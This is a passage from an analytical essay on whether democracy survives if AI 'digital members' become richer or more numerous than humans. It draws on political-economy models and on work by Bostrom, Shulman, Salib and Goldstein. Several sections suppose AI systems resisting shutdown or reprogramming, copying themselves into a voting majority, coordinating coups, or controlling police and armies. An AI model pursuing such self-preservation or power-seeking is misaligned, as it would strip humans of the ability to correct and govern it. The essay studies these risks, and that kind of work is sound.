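The owners would also need a reason to keep paying. OpenAI has proposed a public wealth fund and a shorter working week, but *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* argues that lasting social contracts come from pressure by the people affected, not from offers by the powerful. This is the commitment problem again, since a promise made while workers can still strike may not be kept once they can't. Boix suggests giving every person some capital at birth that they could live on but not sell. People would then depend less on the owners' generosity than they would with a yearly payment,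 but they would still need a government willing to enforce their property rights.

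## What the mechanisms predict for digital members richer than humans

If AI systems kept what they earned instead of passing it to their human owners, a democracy's richest members might not be human. Philosophers and lawyers who have written about this mostly ask what digital minds would deserve or how humans could stay safe among them, and pay less attention to whether democracy would last. Theories about human societies can help predict this, but the predictions depend on how many digital members there are and whether they can vote.

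### A small share of a very large total

Shulman and Bostrom compare three ways of dividing the world's resources: all to humans, all to digital minds, or 99.99% to digital minds and 0.01% to humans. They expect digital minds to make the economy many orders of magnitude larger, so they think the third option might be at least 90% as good for humans as owning everything. If the economy grew a million-fold, for example, 0.01% of it would be a hundred times the size of today's economy.

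In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023), Bostrom and Shulman also suggest a much larger human share, such as 10%, though they consider the case for it weaker than the case for giving everyone a fantastically good life.

Both works treat the division as easier to make than to maintain, because digital minds can multiply quickly. If each had a vote, they could soon be a huge majority and control public spending and property law. An equal basic income shared with a growing digital population would also eventually be too small to keep a human alive. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that the energy one human needs for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, in which case the same energy would support 120 times as many digital minds as humans.

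### Property without votes

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that advanced AI systems should be able to own property, make contracts and sue for damages, because this would make humans safer. They expect a company to shut down or reprogram any system whose goals differ from the company's, and a capable system to resist. These rights would let the two sides trade, which would give both a reason not to fight.

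They illustrate this with a game. If both sides attack, each gets 1,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Trade gives each side only 3 per round, but it can continue indefinitely, and after 1,667 rounds each side's total exceeds the 5,000 from a one-sided attack.

The numbers are only illustrative, but the result depends more on the players' patience than Salib and Goldstein suggest. They write that if players discount future payoffs, trade will generally just need more rounds to beat attacking. But if each side values every round 0.1% less than the one before, an endless series of trades is worth only 3,000, less than a surprise attack. Even patient players should attack if they expect the other side to attack.

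Salib and Goldstein take no firm position on whether AI systems should have the vote. If politics mostly moves money from one group to another, giving AI systems the vote would help them at humans' expense. But it might protect their property from a human government that wanted to tax it away. Salib and Goldstein do oppose giving AI systems a right to copy themselves, since unlimited copying could let AI systems outnumber humans and coordinate against them.

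AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) gives arguments for and against AI personhood. A court could punish an AI system that owned money or computing power by confiscating those assets. But the system could also use its rights to accumulate wealth and power, and a company could create enormous numbers of digital voters. Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing* makes an economic case for giving AI systems property and contract rights. In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) conclude that personhood for today's leading AI systems would be unjustified and disastrous, partly because they doubt these systems have the kind of consciousness that would justify human-like rights.

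Personhood could also protect human owners from having to pay for harm their AI entities cause. Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026) presents Claudio Zucca's argument that owners could split a business among many such entities, each with too little money to pay for the damage it causes. If the entities all ran on the same model, one defect could make them all cause harm at once.

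### The law in 2026

US law does not recognize AI systems as legal persons with their own rights and duties. Since 2022, legislators in 12 states have introduced bills to keep it that way, and Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have enacted them, according to AI Frontiers. Tennessee's governor signed its law in April 2026 (AI Law Wiki, *News-Tennessee-AI-Bills-Signed-April-2026*, 2026). Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed a similar bill in March by 94 votes to 2. In Kentucky, a Democratic legislator is introducing a bill that would also stop people from using AI to avoid criminal liability (James, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, 2026).

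These laws change little for now, since AI systems already had no rights. They mainly stop judges from recognizing AI personhood later. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) objects that none of the laws or bills has an expiry date or requires legislators to reconsider as the science develops. In June, the Nonhuman Rights Project had a court challenge to Utah's law pending.

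The state laws don't settle whether AI agents can run a company, which is itself a legal person and can own property. In May 2026, Argentina's President Javier Milei sent the Senate a bill to create a category of company that AI operates, according to PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* (2026). Each company would still need a human legal representative and a human promoter with unlimited liability, as Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans*. The bill had not become law by late September, when critics quoted in ABC Color's *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (2026) warned that it would let people escape responsibility.

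A company run by AI might accumulate a fortune before any law recognizes a digital member. Anyone who could shut the company down might still control the money.

### A rich digital minority that votes

Suppose digital members are 1% of voters and receive 90% of all income, and the mean income is 100. Human voters set the tax. The redistributive model from earlier, with the same assumption about waste, gives these results:

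| | Tax rate | Income of a human | Income of a digital member |
|---|---|---|---|
| No redistribution | 0% | 10 | 9,000 |
| Human voters choose the tax | 90% | 51 | 959 |
| Digital members spend 5% of their income on wealth defence | 10% | 19 | 7,660 |

Without wealth defence, democracy costs digital members 89% of their income. In the bottom row, where the 10% tax rate is only an illustration, it costs them 15%, so a coup is much less tempting.

 

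Digital members might spend unusually little on defending their wealth, because they could do much of the lawyers' and lobbyists' work themselves. Bostrom and Shulman warn that campaign finance laws assume people coordinate poorly, which might not be true of digital minds. Humans would still gain something from redistribution, but they would lose most of what they could have gained from the vote.

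Cohesion would make a coup more likely. In Houle's results, rich ethnic groups were most dangerous when their members had similar incomes, and digital copies that did the same work for the same pay would have almost identical incomes. Bostrom and Shulman write that copies could have identical motives and might sacrifice themselves for a common goal, so the threat of prison would not deter them the way it deters human officers.

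But digital members might also be very unequal among themselves. Shulman and Bostrom expect newer minds to displace older ones, which might then not earn enough to pay for the hardware they run on. Obsolete members would have good reason to vote with humans for higher taxes, and rich digital members could not count on their support in a coup.

Digital members would need the means for a coup as well as a motive. A coup would probably fail if humans controlled the army, the power supply and the data centres, but if AI systems ran the police and the army, the community would resemble Burundi in 1993, where a rich minority's soldiers could overturn an election. Human voters might be tempted to use force too. Bostrom and Shulman point out that an attacker who hacks or replaces a digital population can leave the hardware intact and take over what it produces. A revolution against digital members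 might therefore destroy much less wealth than one against human factory owners.

The prediction of a coup depends on human voters taxing heavily, and the evidence that unequal democracies redistribute more is weak. It also depends on digital members caring about keeping their income. Designers might be able to choose what digital minds want, and Shulman and Bostrom consider creating minds that reliably support human rights and privileges. But a company with that ability could also make the minds loyal to itself.

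### A rich digital majority

Suppose digital members instead become 90% of voters and receive 99% of all income. Each then earns 11 times as much as a human. The median voter is now a rich digital member, so the redistributive models predict no redistribution and no coup against taxes. By that standard, this democracy should be very safe.

The community's Gini coefficient would be only 0.99 − 0.90 = 0.09, far below that of any real country. A researcher who looked only at this number would think the community had hardly any inequality.

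Humans, however, could become a permanent minority. A party with every human vote would still need about 44% of the digital vote to win. If digital members split more evenly than 56 to 44, human voters could decide elections, and both sides would have to compete for their votes. But digital members might never split that evenly if most of them were copies with the same goals.

The digital majority would gain little from taxing humans, since taking everything humans earned would raise digital incomes by only about 1%. It might care more about particular resources. Salib and Goldstein argue that AI systems short of computer chips would benefit from paying humans to do work that would otherwise use chips. Systems short of energy would have a reason to take the energy that humans need to live. On this argument, a vote on who gets electricity could matter more to humans than a vote on income tax.

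All this assumes that each digital member is rich. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* raises a related objection to *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, that it mixes up the claims of one exceptional mind with the combined claims of a large population. The same problem arises with wealth. The community in the table might have 1,000 humans earning 10 each and 10 digital members earning 9,000 each. If the digital members multiplied to 100,000 and their total earnings stayed the same, each would earn 0.9. The group would still receive 90% of all income, but its members would be poorer than the humans.

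In the redistributive model, humans rather than digital members would then be the rich minority with a motive for a coup, and the digital majority would choose a tax of about 9%. The tax is low because humans have only a tenth of the income, but a real majority could also tax only humans.

A rich digital majority would not need wealth defence against human voters, though its richest members might still use it against other digital members. Humans would need it to protect what they had, but would be least able to afford it. The majority would also control the budget for the police and the army. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that AI systems built to enforce a constitution could protect minority rights. To prevent hidden tricks, the less capable side could design the system and the more capable side could inspect it. This works only if the less capable side can build a system strong enough to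 enforce the constitution.

### Rich digital members without votes

Salib and Goldstein's proposal would probably lead first to digital members who are richer than humans, since it gives AI systems property but not necessarily votes. Elite-competition theory predicts that these members would demand protection from the humans who could tax or seize their wealth, and would demand a share of power if they did not trust that protection.

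How hard they would push depends on what it would cost them. In the earlier example from Ansell and Samuels's theory, a household that earned 5 and would pay 0.7 to rebel needed a 40% chance of success to make rebellion worthwhile. With the same tax rates and public goods, a digital member that earned 500 would need a chance of only about 0.6% if rebellion still cost 0.7. But rebels usually risk their property, and if rebellion cost the digital member 14% of its income, the same share as the household, it would need a 56% chance. Great wealth therefore strengthens the incentive to use cheap forms of pressure, such as lawsuits and publicity, more clearly than the incentive to rebel.

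Secure property rights could remove most of the motive. Salib and Goldstein note that foreign companies and immigrants without citizenship often cannot vote, yet few governments tax them so heavily that their property rights become worthless, because that would destroy the gains from trade. But foreign companies can often leave, and many have a government at home to speak for them. Salib and Goldstein also give a counterexample, the Portuguese Inquisition, which seized the assets of rich merchants of Jewish descent even though this drove away trade.

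Digital members that earn their income by working might also be able to leave, like the owners of mobile capital in Boix's theory, because they could move abroad as data if another country would host them. Those whose wealth consists of data centres would be more like landowners, and would have more reason to seek power at home.

Digital members might not seek the vote if they could defend their wealth without it. Companies already lobby without voting, and digital members could do the same or pay human politicians, unless the law stopped them. The prediction that a rich, excluded group will seek the vote would then fail. That would not mean humans had kept control, because digital members might largely decide the taxes on their own wealth even though only humans could vote.

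Humans would need to control the means of force to keep withholding the vote. Some AI safety advocates, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, worry that rights for AI would prevent humans from switching off dangerous systems. Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, reply that US law could allow a reversible shutdown even of AI systems with fundamental rights, provided there were regular safety reviews. Such a switch would make a digital revolt less likely to succeed. It would also make promises about property harder to believe, because a government could suspend digital members until they paid. Independent courts would have to control the switch to prevent such threats.

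Humans' bargaining position could weaken over time. Salib and Goldstein give an example in which a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning. Each side expects 40% from fighting, so a peaceful deal could leave humans with 40% to 60%. If the digital side's chance of winning rose to 95%, the range for humans would fall to between 4% and 24%.

That gives humans a reason to settle early, but an early settlement might not bind a digital side that later became much stronger. Humans would also risk more by sharing the vote than British landlords did in 1832. The landlords could estimate how many manufacturers would vote, but a small digital electorate could copy itself into a majority.

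### When losing an election costs less

With even a tiny share of the economy Shulman and Bostrom imagine, humans would have incomes far above the level beyond which no democracy fell in Przeworski and Limongi's data. Humans who lost an election could still live very well, and they would risk much more in a civil war than they could gain. This is a strong reason to expect less human revolt than the redistributive models predict.

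Whether wealth makes a loss easier to bear depends on how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. If someone values every doubling of income equally, losing half of $5 million hurts as much as losing half of $50,000. Wealth makes the loss easier to bear only if people eventually have nearly everything they want that money can buy. People also care about their group's standing, as Stewart argues, so some might resent a comfortable life under a government they could never replace.

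Digital members might keep benefiting from extra money at levels of wealth where humans would gain little from it. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that a digital mind could buy faster hardware and so experience more subjective time in each calendar year. Until speeds approached the limits of the technology, doubling what it spent might nearly double that time. Abundance could therefore calm poor humans while leaving rich digital members with almost as strong a reason to resist taxes as before.

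For wealth to discourage people from fighting after they lose an election, the loss must also cost them only money. Someone who could lose their property rights, their energy supply or, for a digital member, their ability to keep running would have a reason to fight however rich they were.

### Institutions and who would lose from them

If digital members were a rich minority, a constitutional limit on their taxes would make a coup less tempting to them, but at the expense of poor humans. In the table's example, a 10% limit would leave each human with 19 instead of 51, or slightly more than 19 if digital members stopped spending money on wealth defence.

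Shulman and Bostrom suggest that people who copy themselves might have to share their vote with the copies, so that nobody could win elections by making voters. Someone who made 99 copies would have a hundredth of a vote, as would each copy. Splitting the vote would be unfair to copies that later developed lives and opinions of their own. It also would not cover newly designed minds, so the community would have to limit their creation as well. If these rules kept digital members in the minority, the conflict over taxing them would remain.

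Reserved seats or a veto for humans would protect them from a digital majority, much as Burundi's quotas protected Tutsi. But digital votes would count for less, and human politicians could use the veto to extract favours unrelated to human safety. If digital members had no votes, courts that protected their property would give them less reason to seek power. However, they would still pay taxes they had no say in, and humans would give up the chance to tax them more heavily later.

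Bostrom and Shulman want several groups to supervise and control AI security forces jointly. Joint control would make a coup harder whichever side has the motive. But the group that would otherwise control the forces would lose an advantage, and everyone might suffer if the supervisors disagreed during an emergency.

Humans could also own a fixed share of the community's wealth, much like the capital that Boix would give everyone at birth. Digital members would have less to invest, and the arrangement would have to survive much faster political change. Bostrom and Shulman warn that if digital speed multiplied the historical rate of wars, revolutions and seizures of property, a human would have to live through an implausible number of them. With a 1% risk of seizure each year, a person has about a 45% chance of avoiding one for 80 years. If events moved ten times as fast and the yearly risk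 rose to 10%, the chance would be less than one in 4,000.

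## How far the human record can be extended to digital members

Theories about human societies can be used to make predictions about digital members, but it is quicker to put new numbers into a statistical result about human countries. Rau and Stokes's simple equation makes this easy because it converts a Gini coefficient into the chance that a democracy is in a spell of erosion.

Suppose digital members receive 99% of all income and make up 10%, 50% or 90% of the population, with equal incomes inside each group.

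| Digital members' share of the population | Gini coefficient | Income of a digital member compared with a human's | Chance of erosion from the equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 89 | 891 times | 74% |
| 50% | 49 | 99 times | 16% |
| 90% | 9 | 11 times | 1% |

These percentages are not forecasts. The 31% chance is for South Africa, the most unequal democracy in the data, which has a coefficient of about 62. The data contain no observations at 89 or 9.

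An equation of this kind gives an answer for any number. In *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals*, the political scientists King and Zeng give the example of a model in which each extra year of education adds $1,000 to a person's annual income. Under that model, 50 extra years would add $50,000. An equation that matched Rau and Stokes's up to South Africa's level of inequality and then stayed flat would fit the data just as well, but it would give 31% for the top row instead of 74%. King and Zeng prove that the largest possible difference between the predictions of two models that fit equally well grows in proportion to the distance from the data, as long as neither model has infinitely steep jumps. The usual confidence intervals don't show this possible difference, because they assume that the model has the right shape.

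The middle row's figure of 49 is within the observed range, but Rau and Stokes's findings give conflicting predictions for that community. The richest 1% receive only 2% of income, less than a tenth of the American figure, so by the findings on the top 1% this democracy should be extremely safe. The poorest half, all of them human, receive 1% of income, so by the findings on the bottom half it should be in great danger.

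Copying can also make a society look equal. Suppose 900 humans share 1% of the income and 100 digital members share the other 99%. If the digital members copy themselves while their total income stays the same, the Gini coefficient falls from 89 to 49 when there are 900 of them, to 9 when there are 8,100, and to zero when there are 89,100. The humans are no better off, but the equation shows a large gain in safety.

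### What it takes to carry a finding over

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright's *Will This Policy Work for You?* (2012) distinguishes the claim that a policy works somewhere from the claim that it will work for us. Her main example is a nutrition programme in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu that gave children extra food and taught mothers about nutrition. Malnutrition fell significantly. The World Bank then funded a similar programme in Bangladesh, but after six years malnutrition was as common in the programme areas as elsewhere.

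The mothers in Bangladesh had learned the programme's lessons, but they did not control the food. In rural areas men did the shopping, and in many homes the mother-in-law was in charge of the women's side of the household. Families often gave the child the programme's food and passed the child's usual share to somebody else.

Theories about the rich could fail in a similar way if a digital member owned a fortune but its maker decided how to spend it.

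Cartwright thinks a finding carries over to a new place only if four conditions hold. Both places must share the causal law, and the new place must have the supporting factors that the cause needs. The people and things involved must play the same roles in both places. Each step between cause and effect must still lead to the next. Rol and Cartwright (2012), in *Warranting the use of causal claims*, add that the mix of supporting factors is probably different in every study. They recommend describing causes more abstractly. For example, a rule about "whoever controls the child's food" would have worked better in Bangladesh than a rule about mothers.

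The computer scientists Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, work out mathematically when a result can move from one population to another, which they call transportability. In their simplest case, researchers test a treatment in Los Angeles and want to know its effect in New York, where people are older:

Effect in New York = sum over age groups of (effect on that group in Los Angeles × that group's share of New York)

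If a treatment helps 20% of younger patients and 60% of older ones, it helps 30% of patients in a city where a quarter are older and 40% in a city where half are. This calculation is valid if people of the same age respond in the same way in both cities. Researchers can reweight results from human groups like this, but for a community with digital members the most important number, how the digital members respond, is missing because there has never been a digital group whose behaviour they could measure.

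A finding about one population may also fail to hold in another that matches it on a statistic. Suppose patients' response to a treatment depends on their age, but researchers know only their language skills, which go with age. Patients in different cities with the same language score may differ in age and so respond differently. The Gini coefficient may be a similar stand-in. If it mostly reflected how often some members had copied themselves, it would reveal little about the grievances and party hostility that may lead to democratic erosion.

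Pearl and Bareinboim's method is to draw a diagram of the causes and mark each mechanism that might differ between the populations. The unmarked mechanisms may allow some results to transfer, but if every mechanism is marked, nothing transfers. The method also requires a known causal effect to start from, usually one measured in an experiment, and research on inequality and democracy has not established one.

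Biologists have a similar problem when they use animals to learn about people. *Comparative process tracing* (Russo, 2009) reviews *Across the Boundaries*, the philosopher Daniel Steel's book on this problem. Steel describes a difficulty he calls the extrapolator's circle: to know that rats are a good guide to humans, a scientist seems to need the same facts about humans that the rat studies were meant to provide. His answer, which *Models and mechanisms* also proposes for animal research, is to learn how a cause works in the animal and then compare it with humans only at the stages where the two are most likely to differ. Researchers did this for aflatoxin, a poison that causes cancer, and found that rats were the closest animal model, although their metabolism differs from ours in important ways. Even a successful comparison supports only a claim about the direction of an effect, for instance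 that aflatoxin can cause cancer in humans too, and does not show how many people will get cancer.

### Where digital members are most likely to differ

The first difficulty is deciding what counts as one member. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine an AI assistant that makes seventeen copies of itself to fix a slow internet connection, and ask whether that is one agent or eighteen. The answer would change inequality statistics. Suppose 900 humans live with 100 digital systems that receive 99% of income, and each system has seventeen copies. Counting each system once gives a Gini coefficient of 89. Counting the copies as well gives 1,800 digital members, which lowers the coefficient to about 32 and the risk calculated with the equation from 74% to 6%.

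Philosophers disagree about how to count AI individuals. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) favours the view that the individual is a model as it runs in one conversation. On a rival view, the individual survives even if the system switches to a different model partway through the conversation. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) lists six things that could count as the individual, including a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), a single running instance and a character that many instances share. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) adds that two systems could have functionally the same self and still be separate candidates for moral concern.

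A law could settle, for practical purposes, how to count AI systems. Arbel and colleagues propose a kind of company that AI systems run and humans own. Each company would hold property in its own name and act only through a secure digital certificate, so a court could count companies instead of copies of an AI system. This would identify whom to sue, but it wouldn't settle who should vote. And since humans would own the companies, the companies' wealth would ultimately belong to humans.

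Even with an agreed rule, nobody can predict the number of digital members. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2026) counts AI systems that show traits such as stable goals, personality and general intelligence, whether or not they are conscious. It estimates that there could be hundreds of millions worldwide by the early 2030s and billions by 2050, with a margin of error of several orders of magnitude. In a country of 300 million people, 33 million digital members would be 10% of the population and 2.7 billion would be 90%. The highest number of digital members in the table is therefore only about 80 times the lowest, a difference well within Shiller's margin of error.

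The redistributive models assume that the rich want to keep their income. Arbel and colleagues give a reason to expect the same of AI agents. An agent needs money, energy and above all computing power to reach its goals, whatever they are, and it cannot run without computing power. An agent with long-term plans would therefore have a reason to resist heavy taxes even if it felt nothing.

But designers could make minds that need very little. Shulman and Bostrom give the example of a mind that wants there to be at least fourteen stars. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a report on expert forecasts, notes that some digital minds may not care about being switched off or taking part in politics, and that companies may train them not to claim rights. If all digital members were like this, humans could tax them at 90% without fear of a coup. But such members might not stay rich for long, because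 others that wanted resources would compete harder to get them. Arbel and colleagues expect a similar process among AI-run companies, with those that waste resources running out of money and computing power.

Copies might find it easier than humans to act together in a coup or revolution, but that depends on their goals. Copies of a mind that wants a certain hospital to exist all want the same hospital, while copies of a mind that wants to be rich each want the money for themselves. Bostrom and Shulman expect copies to have identical motives, which requires goals of the first kind. Arbel and colleagues think groups of AI systems could share goals or be at odds, and they expect AI managers to audit the agents they delegate to. Similarity also makes copies vulnerable, because, as Bostrom and Shulman point out, an attacker could experiment on some copies to find out how to manipulate them, then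 use the same method on the rest.

Boix's argument about mobile wealth applies better to software than to data centres. Bostrom and Shulman note that a group of like-minded copies could spread across several countries, limiting what any one government could do to it. But the most mobile assets may also be the easiest to steal, because copies might earn their living from knowledge that a thief could duplicate. A digital member might therefore escape taxes more easily than a human investor but need more protection from theft. That need would give it a reason to want a strong state.

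The use of force is harder still to predict. Whether revolutionaries gain depends on how much they destroy, which could vary widely with digital members. If humans switched off the members who produced 99% of income, they would destroy nearly everything they hoped to take, unless they could replace those members by running obedient minds on the same hardware, in which case they would destroy very little. Bostrom and Shulman also say that it may become harder to tell who carried out a cyberattack. The threat of retaliation would then deter fewer attackers.

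The two sides may also need each other much less than rich and poor humans do. In Salib and Goldstein's game, trade beats a surprise attack after 1,667 rounds. If the digital side gained only a hundredth as much from each round, trade would take about 167,000 rounds to beat an attack. Gains that small could easily occur in the communities in the table, where humans earn 1% of total income. The Gulf monarchies are the closest human precedent, but not a very close one, because they still depend on foreign workers.

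### Arguments that do not depend on biology

Still, some conclusions about human politics depend little on human nature. The commitment problem, for example, can arise among any parties that pursue goals, think ahead and cannot bind themselves, even if they have no bodies or feelings.

The argument about expropriation is just as general, because any owner, human or digital, has a reason to want limits on a government that can take their property. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests there is a case for giving digital people rights much like those Salib and Goldstein propose. It also warns that some rights could make a takeover easier by giving digital people more legitimate power.

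Arbel and colleagues apply this kind of reasoning to the law. In their view, a penalty deters any competent agent, conscious or not, if it sets back the agent's goals. They compare this with how the law already influences companies, which are not human either. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because the people who run companies can feel shame or go to prison.

Many of the community's voters would also still be human. Voters who let a leader attack the courts because they think the courts serve other people could just as easily think the courts serve digital members. Applying the finding to these voters would extend it to new circumstances, which is a smaller step than extending it to a new kind of mind.

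### What the human models take for granted

The best argument against extrapolating is that digital technology could turn several things that are fixed in models of human politics into choices. In the redistributive models, nobody decides how many poor people there are or what they want. With digital members, a company could redesign what its minds cared about, and a party that was losing elections could try to create more voters, in which case the result of a majority vote would reflect who had created the most.

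Technology might solve the commitment problem. Bostrom and Shulman describe "treaty bots", AI systems that two sides build to enforce an agreement permanently. Acemoglu and Robinson's theory does not depend on biology, but it assumes that the rich cannot make reliable promises to share. If a treaty bot made those promises reliable, the theory would no longer predict democratization, whatever the level of inequality.

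Abstract arguments apply to many different cases partly because they leave so much open. Cartwright discusses the economist Gary Becker, who explained crime, drug addiction and family life by assuming that people maximize whatever they value. Becker could decide in each case what that was, so critics complained that no evidence could count against the theory. The claim that digital members will protect what they value has the same weakness. We cannot use it to predict whether they would fight a 50% income tax until we know what they value and what the tax would cost them.

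The arrival of digital members could also change how humans behave. Steel calls an intervention structure-altering if it changes the causal mechanism itself. Economists know this problem well, since people often change their habits once a government tries to exploit a pattern in them. Existing parties and tax systems developed among human voters, who could not be copied. If a far richer digital group appeared, human voters long divided by class might unite to tax it, or they might divide over whether to work with it. Their response would be hard to predict from past election results.

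### Which findings could carry over

The table separates the reasoning behind each human finding from the numbers.

| Subject | Reasoning that may carry over | Result that holds only for the humans studied |
|---|---|---|
| Coups against redistribution | A rich minority may end majority rule if a coup costs it less than the taxes | Democracies broke down more often where capital's share of income was higher |
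| Concessions under threat | A promise loses its value once the other side can safely break it | A revolution elsewhere in Europe raised the odds of suffrage reform by 75% |
| Newly rich groups | Owners want a say in a government that could take their property | A move from very low to very high income inequality made democratization four to six times as likely |
| Inequality between groups | Members with equal stakes find it easier to act together | The danger disappeared when the Gini coefficient within a group reached about 0.40 |
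| National income | People avoid a fight if they have little to gain and much to lose | No democracy fell at an income above $6,055 per head |
| Wealth defence | A few owners with a lot at stake outspend many voters with little at stake | Strong support among affluent Americans raised a policy's chance of adoption from 18% to 45% |
| Erosion | Voters will not defend institutions that they think serve somebody else | Ten more points on the Gini coefficient roughly doubled the odds |

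Each entry in the middle column depends on the premises above. The first, for example, applies to digital members only if they mind being taxed, can act together and have some means of force. The reasoning about erosion concerns how people feel about unfairness, so it extends most easily to human voters and least easily to digital ones.

The numbers on the right would be useful only if digital members behaved like humans at the stages that matter. Finding that out requires observing them, which is the extrapolator's circle again. Researchers could start by giving present AI agents budgets and testing whether they resist taxes, keep promises to weaker parties or side with their own copies. They would still have to ask whether today's agents are a good guide to later ones. AI-run companies, such as those in Argentina's bill, could provide evidence on a larger scale. But the human legally responsible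 for each company would probably have views on taxes too, which could make it hard to tell whether the company's behavior reflected the AI's preferences or the human's.
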